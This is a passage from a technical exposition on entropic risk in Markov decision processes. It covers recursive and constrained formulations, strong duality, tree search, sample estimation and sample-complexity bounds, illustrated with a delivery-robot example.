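With the recursive measure introduced earlier, beta stays fixed and a stationary policy is optimal even with discounting. Its Bellman equation is

V(x) = minimum over a of { c(x, a) + gamma rho_beta(V(x')) }.

The recursive criterion equals the entropic risk of the total when gamma = 1, by the tower property. The two objectives differ when gamma is below 1, so Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat their theories separately.

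The two can rank policies differently. Suppose the robot crosses only once, at the tenth step, when the discount is 0.9^9 or 0.387:

| Objective (beta = 0.01) | Gravel | Cut through |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk of the discounted total | 4.65 | 4.62 |
| Recursive entropic risk | 4.65 | 6.14 |

The recursive objective favours the gravel path no matter how far in the future it lies, which is probably what the operator wants. Its disadvantage is that its value depends on when information arrives as well as on the costs. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 100 two steps from now. If the outcome is settled only at the last moment, the recursive risk is 12.84. If the robot learns the outcome one step earlier, the recursive risk is 12.26, even though the costs and probabilities are the same and the robot cannot act on the information. The entropic risk of the discounted total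 is 11.76 in both cases.

Hau and colleagues criticise recursive measures for this reason and because they approximate the risk of the total poorly. One of their examples has five independent normal rewards with standard deviation 1. For costs with the same distribution, the CVaR of the total at alpha = 0.05 is 4.61, whereas applying CVaR at each step gives 10.31. With the undiscounted entropic measure, the two calculations give the same result.

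### Planning for every value of beta

Minimising EVaR, or the Chernoff bound on the probability of harm, requires optimal policies for many values of beta. Hau and colleagues solve the EVaR problem on a grid of values, in time proportional to S^2 A (log(1/delta)/delta)^2. For the Chernoff bound, Marthe and colleagues calculate that a grid accurate to within a factor of 1 + epsilon requires about H beta_max/(2 log(1 + epsilon)) policies. Here H is the number of steps, beta_max is the largest risk parameter, and the cost of each step is between −1 and 1. With H = 100, beta_max = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, that is about 5,000 separate planning problems.

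Marthe and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP with a finite horizon, a finite list of policies includes an optimal one for every beta, and each policy on the list is optimal on a finite number of intervals of beta. They call this list the *optimality front*. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 neighbouring policies on the front differ only in the action they choose in one state at one time step.

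They also show how far beta can move before the optimal policy might change. The guaranteed distance is proportional to beta and to the smallest margin by which the best action beats an alternative. In a single crossing of the busy courtyard, with costs divided by 100 to fit their assumptions, the gravel path has a margin of 0.0386 at a rescaled beta of 1. The theorem guarantees that the gravel path stays optimal for beta between about 0.98 and 1.02. It actually stays optimal down to 0.4, so the guarantee can be very conservative.

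Marthe and colleagues tested their method on an inventory-management problem and report strong performance on probability and quantile objectives. The front is also more useful in practice than a single entropic solution, because an operator can calculate the actual probability of harm for each policy on it and choose the policy with the lowest, instead of relying on the Chernoff bound to rank them.

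### Tree search for large problems

Dynamic programming has to calculate a value for every state, which is impossible in many realistic problems. *Monte Carlo tree search* instead simulates many possible futures from the current state, mostly promising ones. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to the entropic objective. At depth h in the tree, the algorithm estimates the entropic risk of each action from simulated costs, using the parameter beta × gamma^h. It then subtracts a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and follows the action with the lowest result.

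The estimate at the root provably converges to the optimal entropic risk. With n simulations, the error shrinks roughly as 1/sqrt(n), but the bound for a single decision contains a factor of exp(2 beta R), where the costs lie between −R and R. At beta = 25 and R = 1, this factor is about 5 × 10^21, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any practical number of simulations.

The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. Santos and colleagues used three test problems, with each run's total cost rescaled to between 0 and 1. In a four-state problem, the agent chooses between a medium cost and a gamble on a low or high one. In a 5 × 3 grid, a lower-cost route crosses three slippery cells and a safer route crosses one, and each slippery cell has a 1% chance of sending the agent into a pit. In the third problem, a robot packs five groceries into bags, with a cost for opening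 bags and a much higher cost for crushed or spilled items. This problem has on the order of 115^5, or 20 billion, states. The table shows the entropic risk over 500 runs with 5,000 simulations each (lower is better). The rival search tracks the accumulated cost and applies the exponential only at the end of a run.

| Problem | beta | Exact planning | Entropic tree search | Rival search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
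| Four states | 5 | 0.2155 | 0.2151 | 0.2424 |
| Four states | 25 | 0.2188 | 0.2188 | 0.2863 |
| Grid | 5 | 0.1245 | 0.1252 | 0.1509 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.1829 | 0.1830 | 0.1864 |
| Bin packing | 25 | – | 0.0683 | 0.0718 |

The entropic search came close to the exact solution in 18 of the 19 settings tried on the two small problems. It can appear to beat the optimum because of sampling error. In the packing problem, raising beta from 1 to 25 cut its accidents from 40 to 7 in 500 runs, while the rival's fell from 40 to 5. The difference between 7 and 5 is well within the margin of error, so the search's advantage in entropic risk did not lead to fewer accidents. All the experiments used gamma = 1, which kept the risk parameter the same at every depth, so they did not test the adjustment for discounting.

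### Dependence on the model

All these results assume that the planner has the right model. Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities, while tree search needs only a simulator that samples from them. The state must also contain everything that affects future costs. In the earlier faulty brake example, a planner that leaves the brake out of the state would underestimate the entropic risk.

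The results also apply only to problems with a single objective. If the planner maximises a separate reward subject to an entropic limit on cost, a Markov policy may not be enough. For the recursive objective, Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study how many samples a planner needs when it has a simulator but does not know the transition probabilities.

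Small errors in the probabilities can change the policy. At beta = 0.01, cutting through a courtyard is better than taking the gravel path only if the accident probability is below 7.4%. The planner in the two-step example used 5% for a quiet courtyard. If that figure came from 5 accidents in 100 test crossings, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval would be 11%, so either route could be better.

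## Entropic risk as the constraint

A planner that only minimises entropic risk would often leave the robot parked. The operator usually wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the risk stays within a limit. Write R for the return of a run and C for its total cost. The problem is then

maximise E[R] subject to rho_beta(C) ≤ d.

This formulation is an ordinary constrained MDP with entropic risk in place of expected cost. With this change, the usual solution method no longer works, and the best policy may have to depend on past costs.

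### The price of risk

With a Lagrange multiplier lambda, the priced objective is

E[R] − lambda (rho_beta(C) − d).

For small beta, the expansion of the entropic risk turns this into approximately

E[R] − lambda E[C] − (lambda beta/2) Var(C) + lambda d.

The multiplier therefore weights the mean cost by lambda and the variance by lambda beta/2. Suppose lambda = 0.02 and beta = 0.01. Policy A, the gravel path, and policy B, the route through the crowd, each have a mean cost of 10, which adds 0.2 to their penalties. Policy B's variance of 900 adds another 0.09, and the higher cumulants raise this extra penalty to 0.117. Policy B is then better only if its reward per run is at least 0.117 higher.

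### Why the price no longer fits into the reward

Subtracting lambda times the cost from the reward at every step works for an expected-cost limit because expected reward and expected cost obey the same Bellman equation. The entropic risk obeys the exponential version instead. Ghosh and Moharrami write out the consequence. In terms of costs, the priced value of taking action a in state x is

r(x, a) + E[V_R(x')] − lambda c(x, a) − (lambda/beta) log E[exp(beta V_C(x'))],

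where V_R is the expected future reward and V_C is the entropic risk of the future cost. The planner cannot merge V_R and V_C into one function of the next state, because the formula averages the first and takes the logarithm of an average exponential of the second.

Two obvious shortcuts change the problem. Maximizing the expected total of r − lambda c brings back the expected-cost limit. Applying the entropic measure to that total instead makes the robot averse to variation in its deliveries as well as in the harm it does.

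An equivalent form of the constraint shows what the charge at each step should be. Since the exponential function is increasing, rho_beta(C) ≤ d holds exactly when

E[exp(beta C)] ≤ exp(beta d).

Let k_t be the cost that the robot has accumulated before step t, and c_t the cost of step t. Then

exp(beta C) − 1 = sum over t of exp(beta k_t) (exp(beta c_t) − 1),

because neighbouring terms cancel. If mu is the price on this exponential form, the reward at step t becomes r_t − mu exp(beta k_t) (exp(beta c_t) − 1). This is again a reward for a single step, but it depends on the accumulated cost. At beta = 0.01, a collision costing 100 carries a charge of 1.72 mu if it is the robot's first and 4.67 mu if it is the second.

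When a robot only minimises entropic risk, the factor exp(beta k_t) cancels out when comparing actions. When entropic risk is the constraint, this factor multiplies the safety penalty but not the reward, so the best next action depends on past accidents.

### A policy that has to remember

A coin toss is enough to show this. The agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 1, depending on the toss, and both results lead to the same state. The agent may then take a reward of 1 at an extra cost of 1, or do nothing. Let beta = 1 and d = 1.

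Suppose the agent takes the reward with probability p_0 after a cost of 0 and with probability p_1 after a cost of 1. The average exponential is

(1/2)[1 + e + p_0 (e − 1) + p_1 e (e − 1)],

and the limit requires this to be at most e. Rearranging gives p_0 + e p_1 ≤ 1. Taking the reward after a cost of 1 thus uses up e times as much of the allowance as taking it after a cost of 0, but earns no more. The best policy takes the reward only after a cost of 0. Its total cost is always 1, and it earns 0.5 on average.

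A Markov policy sees only the current state, so p_0 and p_1 must be equal. The highest probability that meets the limit is then 1/(1 + e), and the average reward is about 0.27. The loss grows with beta:

| beta | Best reward with memory | Best reward without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.047 |

Under the corresponding limit on expected cost, E[C] ≤ 1, an agent without memory can take the reward half the time and earn the full 0.5.

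Ghosh and Moharrami prove the same point with a three-step example. The agent passes at random through a state that gives reward or one that gives utility, then chooses which of the two to collect at the end. A policy that always collects whatever it missed the first time earns an expected reward of 1 and meets the limit exactly. They show that every Markov policy either earns less or breaks the limit. At beta = 1, the best Markov policy earns about 0.77.

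A policy that uses only the current state, the accumulated cost and the time can do as well as any policy that uses the whole past, because the reward and the charge at each step depend on earlier events only through the current state and the accumulated cost.

### Learning under an entropic limit

Ghosh and Moharrami consider an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities over K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Each step yields a reward and a utility, both between 0 and 1 and deterministic given the state, action and time, but the agent observes them only for the state-action pairs it visits. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the entropic value of its total utility above a threshold. Their risk parameter alpha is negative, so beta = |alpha|.

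They start from a formula for the *optimized certainty equivalent* (OCE), a family of risk measures that each involve the best choice of one auxiliary number. For a cost, the entropic member of the family is

rho_beta(C) = minimum over t of { t + (1/beta)(E[exp(beta (C − t))] − 1) }.

We can check the formula by setting the derivative with respect to t to zero, which gives E[exp(beta (C − t))] = 1. The best t is therefore rho_beta(C), where the second term vanishes, and any other t gives a higher value. For policy B at beta = 0.01, t = 10 gives 16.03, t = 20 gives 15.94, and the minimum is the entropic risk, 15.86.

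For a fixed t, the expression contains only an ordinary expected value. The algorithm gives the agent a starting budget of t and subtracts the cost of each step. The agent incurs a safety cost only at the end, equal to (1/beta)(exp(−beta b) − 1), where b is the remaining budget. With the remaining budget as part of the state, standard value iteration works for any fixed t and lambda. In the coin example, a starting budget of 1 leaves the agent with 1 or 0 after the toss, so the two histories now lead to different states.

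Each episode of the algorithm has four stages:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past visits, and add a bonus to the values of actions that the agent has rarely tried.
2. Compute the best policy for the current lambda at every budget on a grid.
3. Choose the starting budget with the highest priced value, and run the policy.
4. Raise lambda if the estimated entropic risk was too high and lower it otherwise, keeping it between 0 and a cap xi.

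Ordinary proofs use strong duality to show that lambda stays bounded. Ghosh and Moharrami argue that strong duality may fail here, so they impose the bound by setting xi = K^(1/4).

They measure performance by regret, the total expected reward lost compared with the best feasible policy, and by the total violation of the limit. With probability at least 1 − delta, and leaving out logarithmic factors other than log(1/delta), the bounds are

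regret: V K^(3/4) + sqrt(H^4 S^2 A log(1/delta)) K^(3/4)

violation: V sqrt(H^3 S^2 A log(1/delta)) K^(3/4)

where V = (exp(|alpha| H) − 1)/|alpha|. They believe these are the first bounds for this problem that grow more slowly than K.

The exponent of 3/4 comes from the budget grid in the estimation error and from the cap in the violation bound. The grid has a spacing of 1/sqrt(K), so it has about 2H sqrt(K) points. The estimation error grows with the square root of the product of K and the number of points, which gives K^(3/4). Regret plus xi times the violation is bounded, but the regret could be as low as −HK because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible one. The violation bound therefore includes HK divided by xi, which is H K^(3/4).

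The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks like K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound also grows with the factor V, which at H = 10 is about 17 for |alpha| = 0.1 and about 22,000 for |alpha| = 1. Even with |alpha| = 0.1, 10 states and 2 actions, the bound falls below 10, the largest violation possible, only after about 350 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but gives little information about how long it takes in practice.

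### Violations that cancel

The violation in the theorem is a sum of signed differences, so cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is d = 40 at beta = 0.1, and the agent alternates between policy B, with an entropic risk of 76.98, and staying parked, with a risk of 0. The average risk is about 38.5, so the total violation is negative even though every second episode exceeds the limit by 36.98. Ghosh and Moharrami leave a stricter measure that prevents this cancellation to future work.

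The average also understates the risk of an episode drawn at random from the sequence, which has a 5% chance of an accident of cost 100 and an entropic risk of 70.05. Adding up the differences E[exp(beta C)] − exp(beta d) would avoid this understatement, because averaging E[exp(beta C)] over the episodes gives its value for a randomly drawn episode. Cautious episodes could still offset dangerous ones, but only as far as they reduce the entropic risk of a randomly drawn episode.

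### The grid-world experiment

Ghosh and Moharrami tested the algorithm for 15,000 episodes on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent moves towards the opposite corner and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. One high-reward cell lies among low-utility cells. The constraint is that the entropic value of the utility should be at least B. The table shows the average policy over the last 20 episodes.

| alpha | B | Reward | Entropic value of utility |
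|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | 2.2 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| −0.0001 | 2.6 | 2.24 | 2.57 |
| −0.0001 | 2.9 | 1.88 | 2.80 |
| −0.01 | 2.2 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| −0.01 | 2.6 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| −0.01 | 2.9 | 1.92 | 2.78 |

With the weaker risk aversion, a stricter limit reduced reward and increased utility, as expected. Neither setting reached 2.9, and the authors note that the algorithm may fail to find a feasible policy when B and |alpha| are large.

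They attribute the lower reward at alpha = −0.01 and B = 2.2 to greater risk aversion, since the agent avoided the risky cell, but both values of alpha are too small to explain the difference. Any route through the grid collects total utility between 0.7 and 3.2, so by Hoeffding's lemma the entropic value at alpha = −0.01 is at most 0.008 below the mean. The policy that earned 2.80 would have an entropic value of at least 2.19 at alpha = −0.01, and a tiny adjustment would bring it up to the limit. Instead, the algorithm settled on a policy that exceeded the limit by 0.56 and earned 0.85 less reward. The experiment shows the method can run on a small problem, but it hardly tests the entropic part of the constraint. It also used smaller exploration bonuses than the theorem requires.

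### Does strong duality fail?

Whether strong duality fails depends on the form of the constraint. An ordinary constraint limits the expected cost, which is linear in the *occupancy measure*, a record of how often a policy visits each state-action pair. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this linearity to prove strong duality under *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to meet the limits with room to spare. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) limits the expected values of nonlinear functions of what happens at a step, and strong duality still follows from linear programming when the states and actions are finite. Strong duality can fail when a nonlinear function is applied outside the expectation, as the logarithm is in the entropic risk.

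A single choice is enough to produce a gap. The robot can stay parked, with reward 0 and cost 0, or make a trip, with reward 1 and cost 2. Let beta = 1 and d = 1. If it makes the trip with probability q, the limit requires 1 + q(e^2 − 1) ≤ e, so the best q is 1/(e + 1) and the highest expected reward is 0.269. The priced objective with the logarithm is

q − lambda (log(1 + q(e^2 − 1)) − 1).

This is a convex function of q, so its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1, where it equals lambda or 1 − lambda. The best multiplier is 1/2, which gives a value of 0.5, almost twice what the robot can achieve. Ghosh and Moharrami are therefore right to doubt strong duality for the form they use.

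The exponential form has no gap in this example. The priced objective is

q − mu (1 + q(e^2 − 1) − e),

which is linear in q. At mu = 1/(e^2 − 1), or about 0.157, every q gives exactly 0.269.

The same argument applies to every problem with a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions. With history-dependent, randomised policies, the possible trajectory distributions are the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Both E[R] and E[exp(beta C)] are linear in the trajectory probabilities, so the constrained problem is a linear program. If it has a solution, its dual has the same value.

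Kumar M, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, set up such a linear program. They add the accumulated exponential to the state, so each entropic limit becomes a limit on an ordinary expected value at the final step. Strong duality can be deduced from their program and standard theory, but the paper does not state it as a result. The program can be very large because the number of possible accumulated costs may grow exponentially with time. It stays manageable if many cost sequences have the same total. For example, when every step costs 0 or 1, a run of 100 steps has only 101 possible totals.

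The last stage of their method removes the policy's dependence on accumulated cost by averaging the action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same state at the same time. The averaged policy can exceed the risk limit. In the coin example, the linear program's policy takes the reward after a cost of 0 and refuses it after a cost of 1. The averaged policy takes it half the time whatever the first cost was, which gives an entropic risk of 1.24, above the limit of 1. The robot therefore has to keep track of its accumulated cost when it runs the policy, as well as during planning.

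### What duality implies for the learning problem

The linear form also suggests a simpler version of Ghosh and Moharrami's algorithm. In the OCE formula, choose t = d instead of searching for the best t. The constraint becomes

d + (1/beta)(E[exp(beta (C − d))] − 1) ≤ d,

which is the exponential constraint again. A starting budget equal to the limit is therefore always sufficient. The gap returns only because the algorithm chooses a new t for every lambda, which turns the expected exponential back into a logarithm.

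With the budget fixed at d, the enlarged problem is an ordinary constrained MDP. If the limit is achievable, some optimal policy depends only on the state, the time and the remaining budget, though it may have to randomise. Ghosh and Moharrami have to assume essentially this, that a Markov policy in the enlarged state space solves their problem, and they leave deriving a condition for it to future work. Slater's condition would also bound the best multiplier by a constant that doesn't grow with K. The sqrt(K) bounds known for ordinary constrained MDPs might then carry over, but proving this would require a new analysis of the budget grid.

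For the infinite-horizon case, Borkar (2023), in *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming*, minimises the long-run growth rate of one exponential cost subject to a limit on the growth rate of another. He treats each growth rate as a game in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities and incurs a relative-entropy penalty for departing from the true ones. Each game is equivalent to a linear program, and a Lagrange multiplier combines the programs for the two costs. An outer loop solves the combined program, then raises the multiplier if the second growth rate exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise.

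These programs average the costs of the actions in a mixture before taking any exponential. Suppose one state has two actions, with costs 0 and 2. The program assigns an equal mixture a cost of 1 per step. A robot that alternates between the actions has a growth rate of 1, but one that tosses a coin at every step has a growth rate of log((1 + e^2)/2), or about 1.43. In this example, the robot must implement the mixture by alternating, because the coin tosses add risk.

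### Limits on the risk of a single step

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* applies the risk measure to the cost at a randomly drawn step instead of the accumulated cost. Step t of a run is drawn with probability (1 − gamma) gamma^t, and the constraint limits the OCE risk of the cost at that step. Since the state and action at the drawn step follow the discounted occupancy measure, the policy doesn't need the accumulated cost as an input.

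For a fixed auxiliary number t in the OCE formula, the problem is an ordinary constrained one with modified rewards, and the paper proves strong duality under Slater's condition. To let t vary, it assumes that Slater's condition holds for every t in some interval around the best value. The constrained problem then has the same value as

maximum over t of { minimum over lambda of { maximum over policies of the priced objective } }

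with t restricted to that interval. A neural network that can approximate every policy to within epsilon changes the value by at most an amount of order epsilon/(1 − gamma). The paper leaves open whether full strong duality, with the minimum over lambda on the outside, holds unconditionally.

Keeping the entropic risk of the cost c at a random step below d is the same as keeping the average of exp(beta c) below exp(beta d). With an expected-reward objective, the problem is therefore an ordinary constrained MDP with exp(beta c) in place of c, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition and no search over t is necessary. This reformulation doesn't work for other OCE measures such as CVaR, where the best t depends on the policy.

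The paper's algorithm treats an existing learning method as a black box that finds a good policy for the current t and lambda, and then adjusts both numbers in small steps. Its experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with random noise in the actions. All of them use CVaR, so they provide no direct evidence about entropic limits. In the navigation tasks, the comparison is with an unconstrained agent trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. The figures are averages over the last 10 evaluation episodes:

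| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents had no violations, but the Button agent lost almost 90% of the reward. Ten episodes without a violation are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a violation rate of up to 26%.

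It is also doubtful that risk aversion produced these results. The safety cost in the navigation tasks is 0 or 1 at every step, so the fraction of steps with a violation determines the distribution of the drawn cost. Limiting the CVaR or the entropic risk of that cost therefore only limits this fraction, as in an ordinary constrained MDP. The tasks with a speed limit are a better test because speed varies continuously. In those tasks, the auxiliary number settled at the upper quantile of the agent's speed, as CVaR theory predicts, and the trained agents moved more cautiously than the unconstrained ones.

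### What the risk of a single step leaves out

A limit on the entropic risk of the cost at a randomly drawn step doesn't account for how costs within a run depend on each other. Suppose a run has ten steps, and each costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The risk of a randomly drawn step is the same whether the steps are independent or perfectly correlated. The total cost, however, has a variance of 10 if the steps are independent and 100 if they are perfectly correlated, since it is then either 0 or 20. At beta = 0.1, the entropic risk of the total is 10.50 for independent steps and 14.34 for correlated ones. A limit of 12 on the risk of the total would allow the independent case and exclude the correlated one, which no limit on the single-step risk can do.

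The reverse can also happen. A robot that alternates between costs of 0 and 2 always ends a ten-step run with a total of 10, so the total carries no risk. The cost of a randomly drawn step still varies as much as before, and the single-step measure penalizes that variation. This may be what a designer wants for motor torque or speed, where peaks cause the damage. For injuries or battery use, where harm adds up over a run, it is better to limit the total.

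### Limits on uncertainty about the model

An entropic limit can also apply to what the engineer doesn't know. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* starts with a Bayesian probability distribution over possible models of the environment. Let R_m be the expected return of a policy if model m is the true one. The problem is

maximise E[R_m] subject to −(1/beta) log E[exp(−beta R_m)] ≥ b,

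where both averages run over the models. The limit charges a policy for doing badly under some plausible models, but takes only the ordinary average over chance events within each model.

This leaves out most of the risk that the earlier constraints cover. Suppose the accident probability of policy B is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so its mean cost is 5 or 15. At beta = 0.01, the entropic risk of the mean cost over the two models is 10.12, while the entropic risk of the cost of a run is 15.86. A limit of 11 on the risk over models would admit policy B, even though it injures someone in one run out of ten on average.

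The algorithm draws several models, simulates runs in each, and adjusts the policy and the multiplier. It applies the multiplier to the exponential form of the constraint, in line with the duality argument. However, the Lagrangian as printed adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, so a positive multiplier would reward the policy for breaking the limit.

The paper also considers only policies without memory, citing the time consistency of the entropic measure. That property doesn't justify the restriction, because past events contain information about which model is true. For example, if one of two corridors is permanently blocked, a robot that remembers its first trip can avoid the blocked corridor afterwards.

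In the simplest experiment, the agent chooses among three assets at beta = 0.9 and b = 1. The returns of the first two are normal, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 6. The third asset's returns follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a long upper tail. An agent without the constraint learned to prefer the second asset, which has the highest mean, while the constrained agent moved entirely to the third. This matches the theory, because the entropic values are −0.45 and −12.2 for the two normal assets and above 1 for the third. The third asset's variance is infinite, so a penalty on variance would have ruled out the only asset that meets the limit by itself.

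The paper also tests the method on CartPole, where the dynamics are deterministic and the only uncertainty is about the model. Compared with risk-neutral training, the constraint reduced the variance of the return by more than half and kept the mean about the same. A method averse only to chance events within a model did not reduce the variance. In an inventory problem with both kinds of uncertainty, the two risk-averse methods performed similarly.

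## Learning from samples: estimation, data requirements and experiments

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the entropic risk exactly, but an agent that learns from experience must estimate it from a sample of runs. The worst runs, which affect the entropic risk most, are often missing from that sample. For policy B, the route through the crowd, the probability that none of twenty test runs contains an accident is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If none does, the estimated entropic risk is 0, while the true value at beta = 0.1 is 76.98.

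### Estimating entropic risk from runs

The obvious estimate replaces the expected value with an average over n runs:

(1/beta) log[ (exp(beta C_1) + ... + exp(beta C_n))/n ].

For twenty runs of policy B at beta = 0.1, the possible results are:

| Accidents in 20 runs | Probability | Estimated entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 70.05 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 76.98 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 81.03 |
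| 4 or more | 0.13 | 83.91 or more |

The average of these estimates is 67.6, more than 9 below the true value. The sample mean of the exponentials is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave. A sample with too few accidents therefore lowers the estimate more than a sample with too many raises it, which makes policies look safer on average than they are.

A few large terms also dominate the sum. If one run in the sample ends in an accident, it contributes 22,026, and the other nineteen runs together contribute 19. If the cost is normally distributed, the runs that contribute most to the expectation lie around beta × sigma standard deviations above the mean, where the tilted distribution is centred. When beta × sigma is 3, only about one run in 740 is at least that costly.

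The *relative variance* of the exponential measures how much this matters:

v = Var(exp(beta C)) / E[exp(beta C)]^2.

For large n, the approximation log(1 + u) ≈ u − u^2/2 gives a bias of about −v/(2 beta n) and a standard error of about sqrt(v/n)/beta. At beta = 0.1, v is 8.99 for policy B, so 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.95 and a bias of only −0.04. For a normal cost, v is exp(beta^2 sigma^2) − 1, which reaches 8,102 when beta × sigma is 3.

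The relative variance v also determines how fast an agent can learn. Essakine and Vernade (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* that it replaces the ordinary variance used in risk-neutral learning. They also note that v equals the chi-squared divergence between the tilted distribution of runs and the actual one, which measures how much the two differ. Learning is therefore slow when the runs that determine the entropic risk differ greatly from those the agent usually sees.

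For a cost between 0 and G, the relative variance is at most

(exp(beta G) − 1)^2 / (4 exp(beta G)),

or roughly exp(beta G)/4 when beta × G is large. The worst case is an accident that costs G and has probability 1/(1 + exp(beta G)). With G = 100 and beta = 0.1, this is one run in 22,027. Such an accident adds less than 0.005 to the mean cost but raises the entropic risk from 0 to 6.93. To estimate the entropic risk with a standard error of 1, an engineer needs about 900 runs for policy B and about 550,000 for this rarer accident.

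Checking a safety limit also takes many samples. Suppose an engineer knows that an accident has a cost of 100 and wants to be 95% confident that the entropic risk at beta = 0.1 is at most 50. The accident probability must then be below 0.0067, and establishing this takes 447 runs without an accident. For a limit of 10, it takes about 38,400 such runs.

### Data requirements with a simulator

A learning agent must estimate the risk of many actions and compare them. Theorists measure how hard this is by *sample complexity*, the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy within epsilon of the best one. In the results below, each reward lies between 0 and 1, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For discounted problems, L = 1/(1 − gamma) is the largest possible discounted return. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

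Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study the recursive measure and give the agent a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair and uses the observed frequencies as its model. It then runs value iteration with the entropic measure in place of the expected value. To estimate the value of every action to within epsilon, it needs at most about

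S A L^2 exp(2 beta L) / (beta^2 epsilon^2)

samples. Their guarantee for finding a good policy has a further factor, the smaller of S and L^2. They also prove a lower bound for both tasks: in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about

S A exp(beta L) / (beta^2 epsilon^2)

samples. A risk-neutral agent needs about S A L^3/epsilon^2, with no exponential factor.

These results left open whether the exponent had to be beta L or 2 beta L. With gamma = 0.99 and beta = 0.1, L is 100, so exp(beta L) is about 22,000 and exp(2 beta L) is about 490 million. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (October 2026) analysed the same algorithm more precisely and reduced the factor in the upper bounds to exp(beta L), which matches the lower bound. The remaining gap is polynomial in L.

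The lower bound only matters if beta is large enough. In the fuller form that Essakine and Vernade quote, the exponential factor is exp(beta × L) − 3, which is negative if beta × L is below about 1.1. At gamma = 0.99, the threshold is a beta of about 0.011. A mildly risk-averse agent may therefore need little more data than a risk-neutral one.

Some risk measures are impossible to learn in this sense. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, consider the OCE family, in which each measure comes from a utility function. They prove that a finite number of samples is enough for all MDPs of a given size exactly when the utility function is finite everywhere. This condition holds for the entropic measure and CVaR but not for the worst-case measure, because an outcome with an arbitrarily small probability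 can change its value. For recursive CVaR over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes, their bound on the number of samples needed to find a good policy is proportional to L^6/alpha^2, with no exponential factor.

### Learning from a fixed dataset or from episodes

Without a simulator that can start in any state, an agent may have to learn from records of an earlier policy, which is called *offline* learning. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* gives an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from these records, then plans with lowered rewards for actions that the records cover poorly. This makes it avoid actions whose risk it can't estimate reliably.

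The amount of data required depends on a coverage coefficient, C_cov. For each state-action pair, one divides the frequency with which the best policy uses the pair, capped at 1/S, by its frequency in the data. C_cov is the largest of these ratios. Suppose there are ten states, and the best policy uses some pair in 10% of steps but the old policy used it in only 0.1%. C_cov is then at least 100. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about

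S C_cov L (exp(beta L) + exp(−beta L) − 2) / (beta^2 epsilon^2)

records. As beta tends to zero, this becomes S C_cov L^3/epsilon^2, the known rate for risk-neutral offline learning. For small epsilon, the algorithm's upper bound is larger by a factor of L/d_min, where d_min is the lowest frequency with which the best policy visits any state. The two bounds therefore agree on the exponential factor, but the upper bound can be very loose if the best policy rarely visits some states.

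Essakine and Vernade study an agent that can choose its actions but must play through whole episodes of H steps. Their objective is the entropic value of the total undiscounted return. The exponential factor depends on G, the highest total reward possible in an episode. For small epsilon, their algorithm needs about

S A H (exp(beta G) − 1)^2 / (exp(beta G) beta^2 epsilon^2)

episodes, and they prove a lower bound of the same form. Apart from a factor of 4, the exponential term is the largest possible relative variance. G is never more than H and can be much smaller if rewards are rare. Previous regret bounds implied a factor of exp(2 beta H).

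The proof of the lower bound uses a problem with about S × A × H combinations of time, state and action, only one of which improves the odds of a good ending, and only slightly. For a risk-averse agent, the proof sets the probability of a bad ending to about exp(−beta H), much like the accident with the largest relative variance. The agent must therefore try each combination often enough to detect a small difference in how often a very rare event occurs.

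Their algorithm computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the average exponential and uses the optimistic one to choose actions. It stops when the uncertainty is small relative to the average exponential. The same analysis reduces the exponential factor in regret bounds from exp(beta H) to exp(beta H/2) when G is about as large as H. Ghosh and Moharrami's regret bound for the constrained problem contains the older factor, exp(beta H). In a test with eight states, the algorithm had lower regret than the other algorithms at every beta tried, and its advantage grew with beta.

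The four settings compare as follows:

| Source of data | Objective | Exponential factor, upper bound | Exponential factor, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
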